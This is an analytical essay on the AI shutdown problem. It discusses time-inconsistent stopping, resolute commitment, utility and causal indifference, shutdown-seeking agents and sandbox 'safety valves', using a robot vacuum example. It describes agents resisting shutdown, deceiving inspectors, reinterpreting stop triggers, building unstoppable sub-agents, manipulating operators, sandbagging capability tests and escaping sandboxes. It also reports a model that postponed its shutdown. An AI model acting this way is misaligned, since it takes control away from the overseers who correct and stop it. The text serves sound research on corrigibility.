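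In other cases the trigger changes the agent's preferences. A gambler plans to leave the casino once he has won $1,000, but when he wins it he keeps playing because winning has made him more willing to take risks. Huang, Nguyen-Huu and Zhou (2019), in *General Stopping Behaviors of Naïve and Non-Committed Sophisticated Agents*, use this example to show why a plan that is best today may not be best later. They note that the three kinds of agent behave identically if their preferences are consistent over time. An agent with a constant discount factor therefore needs no help keeping to its plans, but one of those plans may be to run forever.

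### A payment that the robot never collects

A robot on a rolling horizon can put off stopping like the smoker, just as Lattimore and Hutter's agent put off collecting its payoff. Suppose the vacuum cleaner has finished the third room, so that each step of running is worth 0.6. At any step it can instead stop for good and collect a one-off payment S. It counts the present step and the next four, without discounting. (The set-up and numbers are illustrative.)

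| Plan | Value if S = 2 | Value if S = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Stop now | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Run for two steps, then stop | 3.2 | 5.2 |
| Run for four steps, then stop | 4.4 | 6.4 |
| Run for all five steps | 3.0 | 3.0 |

A naive robot picks the third plan in both columns, as it does whenever S is above 0.6. It runs for one step, the window moves forward by one, and the best plan is again to stop four steps later, so it never stops. Raising the reward to 1,000 doesn't help, because the robot always expects to receive it at the end of its window.

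A sophisticated robot knows that it will face the same choice again later. Suppose the payment S is 4. If the robot expects to stop at a later step inside its window, waiting is worth at least 4.6, so it keeps running. If it expects no stop inside the window, running is worth only 3.0, so it takes the 4 now. Its prediction can therefore match its behaviour only if it includes one stopping step in every five, such as steps 8, 13 and 18. Wherever the robot starts, one of these steps is inside its window, and it stops there. If S is 2, running through the whole window is worth more than stopping now, even if the robot never gets another chance to collect the payment. It therefore runs forever and, unlike the naive robot, expects to. The payment must exceed 3.0 to make the robot stop.

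The argument so far doesn't determine which step in five the robot chooses, but a known final step does. Hu and Zhou (2024), in *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems*, find the sophisticated plan by working back from the end. If the last possible step is step 23, the robot with S = 4 would stop there, since 4 is more than 0.6. It would therefore wait at steps 19 to 22, but stop at step 18 because step 23 is just outside its window from there. By the same reasoning, it would also stop at steps 13 and 8, so a robot that starts at step 4 stops at step 8.

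Hu and Zhou also show how a naive agent can become sophisticated by learning from its own failures. After each attempt, it assumes that its later self will do what it actually did last time. They prove that, with T periods, it needs at most T − 1 rounds of this. In the first round, the vacuum cleaner with S = 4 and a last step at 23 runs to the end. In the next, it expects never to stop in time later, so it stops at once, at step 4. It then expects its later self to stop promptly, so it waits until step 18. In the following rounds it stops at step 4, step 13 and step 4 again, and it finally settles on step 8. But this kind of learning requires repeated attempts, which a robot that stops for good doesn't get unless its makers train it over many runs or restart it with its memory intact.

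A precommitted robot binds itself at step 4 to stop at step 8, which is worth 2.4 + S, where S is the payment for stopping. With S = 2, binding itself is worth 4.4, while a sophisticated robot that can't bind itself gets 3.0. The sophisticated robot would therefore give up as much as 1.4 for a lock that forced it to stop at step 8. With no payment, binding itself would be worth 2.4 and running on 3.0, so it would refuse the lock even if it had to give up nothing for it. Strotz's agents want help keeping to their own plans, but an agent that simply prefers running has no plan to stop, so other people have to supply the commitment.

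### Making a plan to stop hold

A designer can change what the agent gains by stopping. In the example, even an enormous reward won't get the naive robot to stop if the offer stays open, but a reward of 3.1 is enough if the offer expires after the current step.

A designer can also remove the option to continue. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast before his ship came within hearing of the Sirens, because he knew he would want to steer towards them. This works only if the ropes are strong enough to hold him once he hears the song, and an external control on an AI agent similarly works only if the agent can't overcome it when it wants to continue.

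A third approach is to leave the agent's payoffs and options unchanged but build it so that it doesn't reconsider its commitment to stop. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a rational agent could be like this, and much of the argument concerns a puzzle that Gregory Kavka published in 1983. An eccentric billionaire shows you a toxin that will make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. You don't have to drink it to get the money. By the afternoon you will already have the money or not, so drinking will only make you ill.

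Kavka concluded that you probably can't win the money. You know tonight that you will have no reason to drink tomorrow, and you can't intend to do something you expect to have no reason to do. He ruled out tricks such as hiring a hypnotist to implant the intention, or making a side bet that would give you a reason to drink.

The vacuum cleaner is in a similar position if its owner inspects it before first switching it on and will start it only if she predicts that it will stop after the third room. With c = 1, cleaning the three rooms is worth 10 + 3 × 0.6 = 11.8 to the robot. If she predicts that it will keep going, she leaves it off and it gets 0. So the robot benefits from being one that will stop. But after the third room it already has the 11.8, and it would lose 3.0 by stopping.

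The objection to keeping such a plan is that a rational agent chooses acts for their effects, and by the time it has to stop, it has already had the benefit of being disposed to stop and gains nothing more by doing so. The philosopher Edward McClennen disagreed. In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), he defended resolute choice, in which an agent adopts the best plan available and carries it out, even where it would choose differently if it considered the later step on its own. He argued on practical grounds that a sophisticated agent gives up good plans that it expects to abandon, or spends resources on devices to bind itself, while a resolute agent does neither. David Gauthier, who developed a related view, held that carrying out a plan can be rational if the agent does better than it would have done by never adopting the plan. The robot meets this test, since it gets 11.8 with the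 plan and would have got 0 without it.

A critic can answer that a robot which deceives its owner does better still, with 11.8 + 3.0 = 14.8. How much this matters depends on how well she can inspect the robot. If she always starts a robot that will stop, one that will keep running does better on average only if her inspection is poor enough to miss it more than about 80% of the time (0.8 × 14.8 ≈ 11.8). But if the two kinds of robot leave the same records, as Altman's two types can, she will start both, and the practical case for resoluteness is much weaker.

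Michael Bratman's account of intention lies between these positions. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), he argued that intentions are useful because they settle questions. An agent with limited time can't keep reconsidering every decision, and if it did, it couldn't coordinate with others or with its own later actions. So it is reasonable to have habits of not reconsidering, and to follow them even sometimes when reconsidering would have favoured a change. But Bratman didn't extend this to the toxin. In later work he suggested asking how the agent would view its choice once the plan was over. Someone who resists a second drink before a performance will be glad the next morning, while someone who drinks the toxin with the money already in the bank will wish they hadn't.

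A permanent stop fits this test badly, because the agent cannot be glad or sorry afterwards. If we apply the test to the moment just before the stop, a robot with c = 1 resembles the person holding the toxin, because it sees only a loss of 3.0. A robot that has always intended to collect a payment of 4, and has put it off for a thousand steps, is more like the person resisting a drink. Its original plan was good by its own standards at every step, and failed only because the robot kept revising it.

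Whether keeping the plan is rational matters less to a designer than to Kavka's drinker, because training can implant the disposition directly, as the hypnotist would have done, without the agent having to reason its way into it. But the objection could return if the agent can examine its own dispositions. An agent that judges acts by their consequences may classify the disposition to stop as a fault and try to correct it.

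A disposition not to reconsider can also cause mistakes when circumstances change. If the third room is on fire and only the robot can raise the alarm, it should not stop on schedule. An exception for emergencies would solve this, but then the robot has to judge what counts as an emergency, and it gains 3.0 whenever it decides there is one. Letting a person decide avoids that incentive, but it slows the response and brings back the robot's incentive to influence the person.

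Resoluteness offers a way around Thornley's first theorem, which assumes that an agent judges each action by its predicted results. A resolute robot doesn't do this when it should stop. But if it is resolute only about stopping once the trigger has occurred, it still judges its earlier actions that way. It knows it will stop if the owner presses the button and expects to lose 3.0 as a result, so it has the same reason as before to keep her from pressing it. If the trigger is finishing the task, it has a reason to leave a corner of the third room dirty. The robot therefore also has to be resolute about not interfering with the trigger.

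### How a commitment erodes

An agent that can rewrite its own program might remove the commitment to stop. Whether it has a reason to do so depends partly on whether the commitment is part of its goal. If the commitment is a separate rule that overrides the goal, removing it helps the agent achieve the goal. If the commitment is part of the goal, the agent normally has a reason to protect it, because a successor with different goals would do worse by the agent's present goals.

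Holtman shows that an agent can be bribed to give up this protection. In one simulation, a creature he calls the Bribal Cat offers his factory agent free petrol cars if it deletes the part of its reward function that keeps it from lobbying over the button. The agent refuses four cars but accepts six, because by its own reward function six cars are worth more than the safeguard. Its successor then lobbies to delay the button press.

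Holtman then adds a penalty of 10,000 points for any change to the reward function, and the agent refuses any offer below 5,006 cars. But he warns that if the penalty is too high, the agent might devote a lot of resources to protecting its reward function from unlikely dangers such as giant meteorites. Someone could also easily blackmail it into handing over two cars by threatening to alter its reward function, even if the threat wasn't very credible.

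An agent can also keep the commitment but change how it interprets the words. "Finished" might come to include a final check, and then a second check to verify the first. Kimi K3 did something similar when it postponed a shutdown because a fix had not been submitted. A robot with c = 1 can do this without deceiving anyone. If several readings of the trigger are plausible and it acts on the one that scores best, it will tend to choose a reading that lets it keep running.

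A commitment that binds "this agent" may also fail if the system changes so much that it treats the commitment as somebody else's. Arbel and colleagues compare an AI system that gradually receives new weights, instructions and memories to the ship of Theseus, whose planks are replaced one by one until none of the originals is left. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* holds that a change of model need not break an agent's authorised lineage. A commitment attached to that lineage would survive a model update that would end a commitment attached to one particular model. It would still need to be stored where the agent can't edit it, because a commitment that exists only as a line in the agent's notes disappears if the agent shortens the notes and leaves that line out.

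A commitment could disappear without any agent removing it, if people or programs keep copying agents with small changes and the ones that run longest leave the most copies. Shkolnikov built a simple simulation of this kind of selection. A controller with twenty adjustable numbers steers a simulated bacterium for a limited lifetime, and it ages twenty times more slowly near food. When its lifetime ends, a slightly altered copy of a surviving controller replaces it. No controller receives a reward or an instruction to seek food, but in one version the share of time spent near food rose from 3.4% to between 68% and 86%.

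In another version, selection produced a strategy that Shkolnikov hadn't intended, a constant backward push that kept the body near the food without using its sensors. None of the controllers had a commitment to stop, and they were far simpler than a language model. But the mechanism doesn't depend on what the controllers compute. Among agents copied in this way, any variant that interpreted its trigger for stopping a little more loosely would run longer and leave more copies, even if no agent in the lineage ever preferred running to stopping.

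## Paying an agent to stop or giving it stopping as a goal

A commitment to stop is easier for an agent to keep if it loses nothing by stopping. Some proposals try to arrange this through the agent's payoffs, either by compensating it for what it would lose or by making being stopped its goal.

### How large the payment has to be

After the third room, the robot vacuum cleaner gains 0.6 points from every further step of running. A designer can offset this with a payment, a number of points added to the robot's reward when it stops. (The amounts in this example are illustrative.)

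Suppose the designer offers the payment only once, before step 4, to a robot that adds up the value of the next five steps without discounting. Continuing to run is worth 5 × 0.6 = 3.0, so the robot accepts the payment only if it is more than 3.

A robot with no end date and a discount factor of 0.9 needs more. Suppose the offer is always open and the payment is S. The robot can stop now for S, or run for one more step and then stop, which is worth 0.6 + 0.9S. Stopping now is at least as good if

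$$S\ \ge\ 0.6+0.9\,S,\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad S\ \ge\ \frac{0.6}{1-0.9}=6$$

If the payment for stopping, S, is 5, running for one more step is worth 5.1 and running forever is worth 6, so the robot never stops. If S is 7, waiting a step reduces the total to 6.9, so it stops at once. If S is 6, it is indifferent. Raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 raises this threshold to 60. An open offer works on this robot only because its discount factor is constant. A naive robot with a rolling five-step window would put off collecting even an enormous payment.

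A designer who isn't sure of the threshold might offer far more than the robot could lose. If the robot gets the payment when a person presses its shutdown button, an offer that large gives it a reason to cause a press instead of preventing one. The table uses the earlier example of a robot that can prevent a press, leave the button alone or cause a press. The chance of a press is 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, respectively, and continuing to run is worth 3.0 to the robot.

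| Action | Payment of 2 | Payment of 3 | Payment of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent | 2.9 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| Leave | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Cause | 2.1 | 3.0 | 3.9 |

The robot protects itself from the button if the payment is 2 and tries to get the button pressed if the payment is 4. Only a payment of exactly 3 gives it no reason to interfere.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) proved in *Corrigibility* that if the payoff for shutting down is low enough, an agent will accept a worse result in its work to make people less likely to press its shutdown button. If the payoff is high enough, it will do the same to make them more likely to press it. They consider the second case potentially very dangerous, because an agent that can't reach its own button might do something harmful so that people press it.

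The payment needn't be exact if the robot loses enough points by interfering with the button. If interfering in either direction loses it 0.3 points, the robot leaves the button alone for any payment between 2.25 and 3.75. If interfering loses it only 0.03 points, the range shrinks to between about 2.93 and 3.08. A more capable agent will probably find ways to interfere that lose it fewer points, so the designer has to set the payment more precisely for agents with which mistakes matter more.

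The right payment also changes as the robot works. With a fixed horizon of eight steps, the robot would lose 13.6 points if somebody stopped it before step 3, because it hasn't yet earned the 10 points for finishing. It would lose 3.0 points before step 4 and 0.6 before step 8. A constant payment of 3.0 would be far too small before step 3 and too large from step 5 onwards.

### Utility indifference

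Utility indifference is a method for keeping the payment equal to the loss at every point. Stuart Armstrong's *Utility indifference* (2010) proposes it for a case in which people don't fully understand an AI's goals. In the paper's example, someone holds a detonator, ready to blow up the AI if it turns against humanity. An AI that wanted to survive would first take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. An AI that didn't care whether the explosives went off would have no reason to do this, so people could still destroy it.

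Armstrong's method groups all the possible futures that share the same history up to some event, such as the detonation signal. In each group, it compares the average value of the futures with the event to the average value of those without it, then adds the difference to every future with the event. If the average is 0 with the event and 3 without it, each future with the event gains 3 points. The agent still ranks these futures in the same order relative to one another, but it no longer cares how likely the event is.

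The designer doesn't need to understand the agent's goals to do this, but must be able to read and change the function that represents them. Armstrong also recommends using an event whose probability stays fixed, such as a quantum measurement. If the agent became certain that one outcome was impossible, the correction could require dividing zero by zero.

Soares and colleagues applied the idea to a shutdown button. Their agent acts once, finds out whether anyone has pressed the button, and acts again. It has a normal utility function, U_N, for its work, and a shutdown utility function, U_S, that rewards shutting down properly. If nobody presses the button, its score is U_N. If somebody does, its score is U_S plus a correction f, which depends on its first action, a₁:

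$$f(a_1)=\mathbb{E}[U_N\mid\text{no press};\,a_1]-\mathbb{E}[U_S\mid\text{press};\,a_1]$$

The first term is a bonus equal to what the agent would expect to earn if nobody pressed the button. The second subtracts whatever the agent expects to earn by shutting down, so that it doesn't collect both.

Before step 4, running on is worth 3.0 to the vacuum cleaner. Suppose U_S is 1 if it shuts down after a press and 0 if it doesn't. The correction is then 3.0 − 1 = 2.0. If somebody presses the button, shutting down gives the robot 1 + 2.0 = 3.0 and refusing gives it 0 + 2.0 = 2.0, so it shuts down. Before it knows about a press, it expects 3.0 whether or not the button is pressed, so it has no reason to influence the button. One step later, running on is worth 2.4 and the correction falls to 1.4. In a longer task, the designer needs a correction for every possible history, because otherwise an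 agent that was indifferent at the start could win a lottery and then have a great deal to lose.

Soares and colleagues prove that this agent shuts down once the button is pressed and won't sacrifice any of its work to change the chance of a press. Before a press, it acts exactly like an agent that maximises U_N and believes that nobody will press the button. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, call this "effective disbelief" and treat it as one possible aim of such methods, but it causes most of the problems when the method is used for a shutdown button.

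### Why indifference isn't enough

*Utility indifference*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, also requires that the agent want its switch to keep working, even if it can modify itself. An agent that acts as though nobody will ever use the switch has no reason to keep it working. Soares and colleagues give the example of such an agent writing the software for heavy machinery on a building site. It wouldn't accept even the slightest inconvenience to make the machines respond to a shutdown order.

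A severe penalty in U_S doesn't help, because the correction cancels it. Suppose the vacuum cleaner builds a helper robot and can save 0.1 points by leaving out the part that receives stop orders. U_S is 1 if both machines stop after a press and −100 if the helper keeps going.

| | Helper can receive a stop order | Helper can't |
|---|---|---|
| Score if nobody presses | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| U_S after a press | 1 | −100 |
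| Correction | 2.0 | 103.1 |
| Score after a press | 3.0 | 3.1 |

The robot leaves out the part that would keep it stoppable. Holtman's factory agent had the same problem until he added a separate penalty for it. Soares and colleagues see a conflict between two of their own requirements, because an agent can't behave exactly like a maximiser of U_N, its normal utility function, before the shutdown button is pressed and also give up some U_N to stay stoppable.

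The correction can even give the agent a reason to press its own button. Suppose the agent will get 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. But if it builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads, so the agent expects 10 if nobody presses it. The correction gives it the same score after a press, so it now expects 10 in every case, even though the coin is no more likely to land heads. Soares and colleagues warn that an agent unable to reach its button might commit itself to behaving destructively after any disappointment, so that people press the button for it.

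### Routes around the button

An agent with no preference about a button can still avoid it for other reasons. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, examines this with agents that learn what a person wants from her instructions. (CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the approach behind the off-switch game.) In his example, an agent can take a safe action worth 1 to the person or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. One agent in ten has a sign error in its reward function, so it counts the loss of 50 as a large gain and always takes the risky action. The person therefore loses 50 in 5% of cases, which outweighs anything she can gain in the others.

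A built-in rule to obey shutdown orders solves the problem if the agent must pass a point where it can receive one. The person asks for the safe action and orders the agent to shut down if it goes the other way. She then gets 1 from a sound agent and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But the faulty agent will avoid the point where it can receive the order if there is a way around it.

Carey then tries to fix this through the agent's payoffs. With a large reward for shutting down, the faulty agent goes to the button, but so does the sound one, and the person gets no work from either. With a reward equal to what the agent expects on reaching the button, the result depends on whether the detour brings the agent a tiny loss or a tiny gain. The agent takes the direct route if the detour brings a loss, which lets the person stop it, but takes the detour if it brings a gain. Carey points out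 that a gain is just as realistic, because the agent might find another use for the shutdown mechanism's parts or computing power.

Carey calls this a very naive form of indifference, but Soares and colleagues' formula has the same weakness. Their agent picks whichever action scores best if nobody presses the button, so it will take a detour for even a tiny gain. A designer could instead keep the agent exactly indifferent between being shut down and avoiding shutdown, but then nothing would determine which it chose. If it always let the person make the choice, she would have to decide whenever one of its actions affected the chance of a shutdown, leaving the agent little autonomy.

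### A weak form of obedience

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) sets out three conditions an agent must meet for a person to control its shutdown. First, it must shut down whenever she asks, along with any sub-agents it has created. A chatbot that opened a new window after a user told it to stop would fail this condition. Second, it must leave her *vigilant*, meaning that she asks for a shutdown whenever, given what she can observe, she would be better off with one. Third, it must be *cautious*, meaning that shutting it down never leaves her worse off than some neutral level. Without this third condition, an agent could obey every order and still keep running by making itself indispensable.

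Carey and Everitt prove that utility indifference guarantees only a weak form of obedience to shutdown requests. The agent obeys the requests that occur when it follows its policy, but it might not obey one in a situation where its policy normally prevents a human from asking.

Even the weak version depends on several assumptions. The person must stay vigilant when the agent is indifferent, and a full shutdown must still be possible whatever the agent did beforehand. The second assumption fails if the agent has already built a sub-agent that can't receive a stop command. Carey and Everitt therefore conclude that utility indifference can leave sub-agents that nobody can stop.

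*Causal indifference*, a later method, fixes this problem. The agent prepares for both a world in which somebody presses the button and one in which nobody does, and it treats the odds as beyond its control. If the vacuum cleaner gives the two worlds equal weight, a helper that can stop scores 3.0 + 1 = 4.0 and one that can't scores 3.1 − 100 = −96.9, so the vacuum cleaner includes the receiver. The arm in the coin example no longer helps either, because the agent judges the coin toss as if it were independent of the button's state.

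Causal indifference doesn't stop an agent from manipulating people for other benefits. In one of Carey and Everitt's examples, an operator wants a shutdown half the time but may fail to ask for one if the agent has manipulated her. Manipulating her also earns the agent a little extra reward. Under either kind of indifference, the agent manipulates her for that reward and then obeys her. On average, she ends up worse off than if it had simply shut down.

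Carey and Everitt suggest making obedience, vigilance and caution strict limits on what the agent may do. They acknowledge that vigilance and caution depend on what the person really values. A designer who could already specify those values would need a shutdown button much less.

### Shutdown as the only goal

In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson (2024) propose building agents whose only final goal is to be shut down, instead of trying to balance an agent's incentives to stop and to continue. Such an agent would be useless if it could stop at once, so people block its shutdown until it has done enough work. The agent works because that is the easiest way for it to get shut down. Martin, Everitt and Hutter's agents with negative rewards would also seek death, but Goldstein and Robinson add a way to get work out of the agent first.

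The obstacles also test for dangerous abilities. If people worry that an AI might learn to hack, they can put its shutdown button in a safe that only a skilled codebreaker could open. If they worry that it might get onto the internet, they can publish the shutdown procedure on a website. An AI that gains either ability uses it to shut itself down.

An agent whose goal is to stop has no reason to hide what it can do, unlike an agent that would lose by passing a capability test. For example, a vacuum cleaner with this goal will open a locked door to reach its power switch as soon as it can.

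Goldstein and Robinson also argue that shutdown is a safer goal than most because an agent can't keep pursuing it after success. An AI that wants at least a thousand paperclips may make a million and still not be completely sure that it has a thousand, so it could keep gathering resources to reduce the doubt. An AI that has shut down can't do this, although it might take precautions beforehand. If the shutdown is temporary, for example, it might first set up defences to keep people from permanently disabling it while it is off.

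Their other argument is that shutdown is easier to describe and reward than human flourishing. A designer could define shutdown as computing use below some threshold and reward an agent in training every time it presses its button. Soares and colleagues are less optimistic that shutdown is easy to define. An agent in charge of heavy machinery could endanger people nearby by cutting its computing use to zero, and safely taking down a half-finished building might require parts of the agent to keep running for days.

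Training could also give the AI the wrong goal. Goldstein and Robinson point out that it might come to care about pressing the button itself, and disconnect it from the shutdown mechanism so that it can keep pressing. It might learn to maximise the number of times it shuts down. If it regarded every copy or similar system as part of itself, it might try to destroy them all. Thorstad, explaining the theorems on power-seeking, notes that an agent prefers shutdown only under a very particular reward function. Training could therefore miss the intended goal in many ways, though this doesn't make the goal impossible to train.

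### Manipulating people into pressing the button

Soares and colleagues' warning about large payments applies fully to an agent that wants only to be shut down, since it might frighten or annoy people until they switch it off. Goldstein and Robinson distinguish two risks here. The manipulation could do harm, or people could end up switching the AI off so often that it does no useful work.

They reply that both are signs of badly designed obstacles, which designers can improve after a failure because the AI has shut down. Suppose an AI meant to draw cute animals produces disturbing pictures to get itself switched off. Its makers can respond by shutting it down slowly, leaving it running for a while with too little computing power to manipulate anyone.

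Suppose shutdown is worth 10 points to the vacuum cleaner, which discounts by 0.9 a step. If each room takes one step, cleaning three rooms and then shutting down is worth 10 × 0.9³, or about 7.3. If breaking a lamp gets the robot switched off at once, it breaks the lamp, because immediate shutdown is worth the full 10. If breaking the lamp leads to ten steps of near-shutdown first, shutdown is worth only about 3.5, so the robot cleans the rooms. But a robot that doesn't discount gives shutdown the same value however late it comes. It would need some other reason to clean, such as a lower chance of being switched off at all if it misbehaves.

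The reply is convincing when the first failure does little damage, as with the pictures, but much weaker when an AI's first attempt at manipulation is a credible threat to a hospital. Goldstein and Robinson are open to the possibility that nobody can design adequate obstacles for a superintelligent agent, though they don't think it would be easy to produce a good argument for this.

They also accept that lost work is a "safety tax", which might tempt some companies to build AI without the safeguard. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* argues that people should find out how far systems really resist shutdown before deciding whether such a tax is justified. Goldstein and Robinson say developers could avoid the tax by using shutdown-seeking AI only while testing a development process, and then deploying systems with ordinary goals. But the deployed systems would no longer shut themselves down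 if they gained a dangerous ability.

An AI that is told it will be shut down once it has made enough paperclips might also build sub-agents that don't have shutdown as a goal. Goldstein and Robinson expect it to build safe ones, because it would risk losing control of them just as people risk losing control of AI. This seems too hopeful, because an agent that cares only about its own shutdown has no reason to worry about what its sub-agents do afterward.

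Goldstein and Robinson don't claim that their agent is corrigible. It might resist any attempt to replace its goal, because a new goal would make it less likely to shut down. They favor their approach over utility indifference because they think developers could train an agent to seek shutdown, but would find it considerably harder to give it exactly the right balance between shutdown and normal work.

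### Shutdown first, useful work second

In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026), the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer describes an AI whose primary goal is to shut down and whose fallback, if it can't, is to do useful work. He compares this to a safety valve that opens when pressure reaches a certain level, with the AI's capability as the pressure.

The AI runs inside two nested sandboxes, restricted computing environments that it isn't supposed to leave. Its makers build the outer one as strong as they can. They deliberately make the inner one weak, so that the AI can escape it using any ability that is close to dangerous. Just outside the inner sandbox, they put a simple, fast shutdown button. For instance, the inner sandbox could open after a single visit to a particular public website. If the makers fear that the AI might manipulate people, they could have it open when the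 AI solves puzzles about what other people are thinking. These puzzles should be easier than manipulating people, so that the AI can reach the button before it becomes dangerous.

Conitzer's design doesn't rely on people to order a stop, so nobody has to recognise the danger in time or resist the temptation to keep using a profitable system. He describes it as a tripwire that the AI wants to trigger, so it combines a built-in goal with an external control.

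He also works out what it would take to prove that the design is safe. He describes an AI by a *capabilities vector*, a list of numbers that gives its level in each ability. His assumption is that for every dangerous vector there is another vector, lower in every ability, for which four things hold:

- An AI at or above the lower vector can break out of the inner sandbox.
- Before anyone tries an AI with the dangerous vector, people will try one that lies between the two and finish evaluating it.
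- That AI will immediately break out of the inner sandbox and press the button.
- People will then immediately stop creating stronger AI.

His informal theorem is that, under these assumptions, nobody ever creates an AI with a dangerous capabilities vector. The proof is by contradiction. If somebody did create one, people would already have tried a weaker AI that could reach the button. That AI would have pressed the button, and people would not have gone on to create the dangerous one.

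Suppose a single score measures capability, AI becomes dangerous at 80, and a system can escape the inner sandbox at 50. If developers test systems at 40 and 60, the system at 60 presses the button and the developers stop. If they go straight from 40 to 85, they get no warning. If capability consists of several abilities, developers also need to anticipate different combinations of them. For example, an AI that is very good at hacking but poor at understanding people needs an exit it can open by hacking alone.

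Conitzer calls the assumptions rather strong and says the exercise shows how hard it is to make such a scheme foolproof. He suggests the more modest aim of proving that a shutdown goal never makes other safety measures worse. Even that proof would need an assumption, because an unexpectedly powerful AI that stayed on might be good for people.

### Conitzer's objections to his own proposal

**Harmful ways of stopping.** An AI that wants to shut down might blow up the world to do it. It might also create other powerful AI systems to make sure it stays off, or spend a long time rearranging the world so that its plan can't fail. Conitzer would tell the AI to shut down quickly and gracefully, but "gracefully" is hard to specify. An AI whose goal is to press the shutdown button might find a way to press it without shutting down, while one whose goal is to be off might ignore the button and use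 a worse method. He suggests making the goal to shut down by pressing the button.

The AI might spend all its time trying to escape from the sandbox instead of working. Conitzer thinks this could well happen if someone simply gave these goals to a current language model. He expects that designers can make it best for the AI to try briefly, then give up for a good while and work. Even so, a company might leave out the safeguard to save the little time the AI would spend trying to escape.

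An AI could work well for years, until people relied on it for essential services, and then find a way to shut itself down. Going back to an earlier model might not help, because if the AI used a widely publicised discovery to shut itself down, earlier models could use it too. Conitzer therefore prefers puzzles that an AI either solves straight away or never solves.

After an AI shuts itself down, its developers might strengthen the inner sandbox and restart the AI. If they did this every time, they would eventually have an AI that was dangerous but still couldn't reach the button. This breaks the fourth assumption, and nothing in the AI's goals can prevent it. Competition between companies would make developers more likely to do this.

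An AI could also have the right instructions and follow them badly. Conitzer gives the example of a language model with a higher-level instruction to complete all its objectives. If its makers told it to shut down and, failing that, to do useful work, it might delay shutting down until it had finished the work as well as possible.

### Staying on to approach shutdown

Rewarding an agent for progress towards shutdown can keep it running. Marklund and colleagues show how this could happen when a reward function treats a means as an end. In their basic example, an agent moves between three states. It usually waits a long time in the first, which has a reward of 0, then passes through a stepping stone with a reward of −1 to reach a goal with a reward of M, and returns to the start. It can also stay on the stepping stone indefinitely.

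Suppose M is 20 and the agent has a 1% chance of leaving the first state at each step. An agent with the correct rewards keeps cycling through the states and averages about 0.19 per step. Suppose instead that a learned reward function makes one mistake and gives the stepping stone a small positive reward, because people value being close to the goal. If that reward is above about 0.2, just 1% of the reward for the goal, the agent maximizes its learned reward by staying on the stepping stone for ever. Its true average is then −1, the worst possible. Marklund and colleagues prove that even a slight mistake of this kind has the same effect if M is large enough and the chance of leaving the first state is small enough.

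The effect is strongest when an agent can't return to the goal often but can easily stay just short of it. In an earlier experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent had to climb a ladder on the way to a key. Its learned reward function gave it credit for reaching the top of the ladder, so it stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

Permanent shutdown is an extreme case, because an agent can reach it only once. Suppose the vacuum cleaner earns a one-off reward for powering down, but its learned reward function also gives it 0.6 points for every step it spends on its dock, one move from being off. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying on the dock is worth 6 points, so the vacuum cleaner stays there forever if the reward for powering down is below 6. A robot that gains 0.6 points a step just for running has the same threshold, although here the designer wanted the robot to stop.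 Marklund and colleagues argue for the shutdown example but didn't test it in an experiment.

### If the agent already values running

All these methods could in principle help with an agent that values continuation only as a means, provided its designers know what it is trying to achieve. An agent that values continuation as an end is harder to compensate. Altman's Type A agent values only its own time alive, so nothing that happens after a permanent stop could compensate it. The designer would have to change what it values. Compensation can work for a robot with c = 1 that also has other goals, but only if the designer knows about c.

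Suppose c = 1 arose unintentionally in training and the designer knows only about the 10 points for clean rooms. After the third room, the designer calculates that the robot has nothing left to gain and sets the bonus for lost work at zero. But the robot would still lose 3.0 by stopping. A shutdown reward of 1 wouldn't make it obey, because it would still be 2.0 better off refusing.

Armstrong's method would cover c without anyone having to understand c, because it adjusts the agent's whole utility function. But this requires a utility function that people can find and edit, and nobody writes down the goals of a large language model in that form. If designers could edit the function that precisely, they might do better to remove c altogether.

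A shutdown goal has a similar limitation. It works if shutdown is the agent's only goal or outranks all the others, but an agent that already values running for its own sake has a competing goal. Training might replace that goal or only hide it. Conitzer lists the possibility of a capable AI starting to care about self-preservation for its own sake, and Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge that an AI could lose its wish to shut down.

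The safety valve would then fail without any visible sign. People would see that the AI never left the inner sandbox and might conclude that it couldn't, when it could reach the button but preferred not to press it. They could separately test whether it can solve the puzzles that open the sandbox, but an AI that wants to keep running has a reason to fail that test too.

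## Training an agent not to care how long it runs

A reward for stopping has to match what the agent loses by stopping, and that loss changes as the agent works. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) avoids this problem by proposing agents that have no preference between a short run and a long one, whatever happens in either. POST stands for "preferences only between same-length trajectories". A trajectory is a possible sequence of situations the agent meets and actions it takes until it shuts down. Thornley offers the idea as a third line of defence, for use if developers fail both to make an agent want what people want and to make it reliably averse to resisting shutdown.

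### Which runs the agent ranks

An agent satisfies POST if it meets two conditions:

- It has a preference between many pairs of runs that end after the same number of steps.
- It has no preference between any two runs that end after different numbers of steps.

"Preference" here describes behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it picks X every time it has to choose between them, and it lacks a preference if it picks at random.

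Suppose the robot vacuum cleaner can run for three steps or eight, and can clean one room or three in a run of either length.

| Choice | What a POST robot does |
|---|---|
| Short run, one room, or short run, three rooms | Always cleans three |
| Long run, one room, or long run, three rooms | Always cleans three |
| Short run, one room, or long run, one room | Picks at random |
| Short run, one room, or long run, three rooms | Picks at random |
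| Short run, three rooms, or long run, one room | Picks at random |
| Short run, three rooms, or long run, three rooms | Picks at random |

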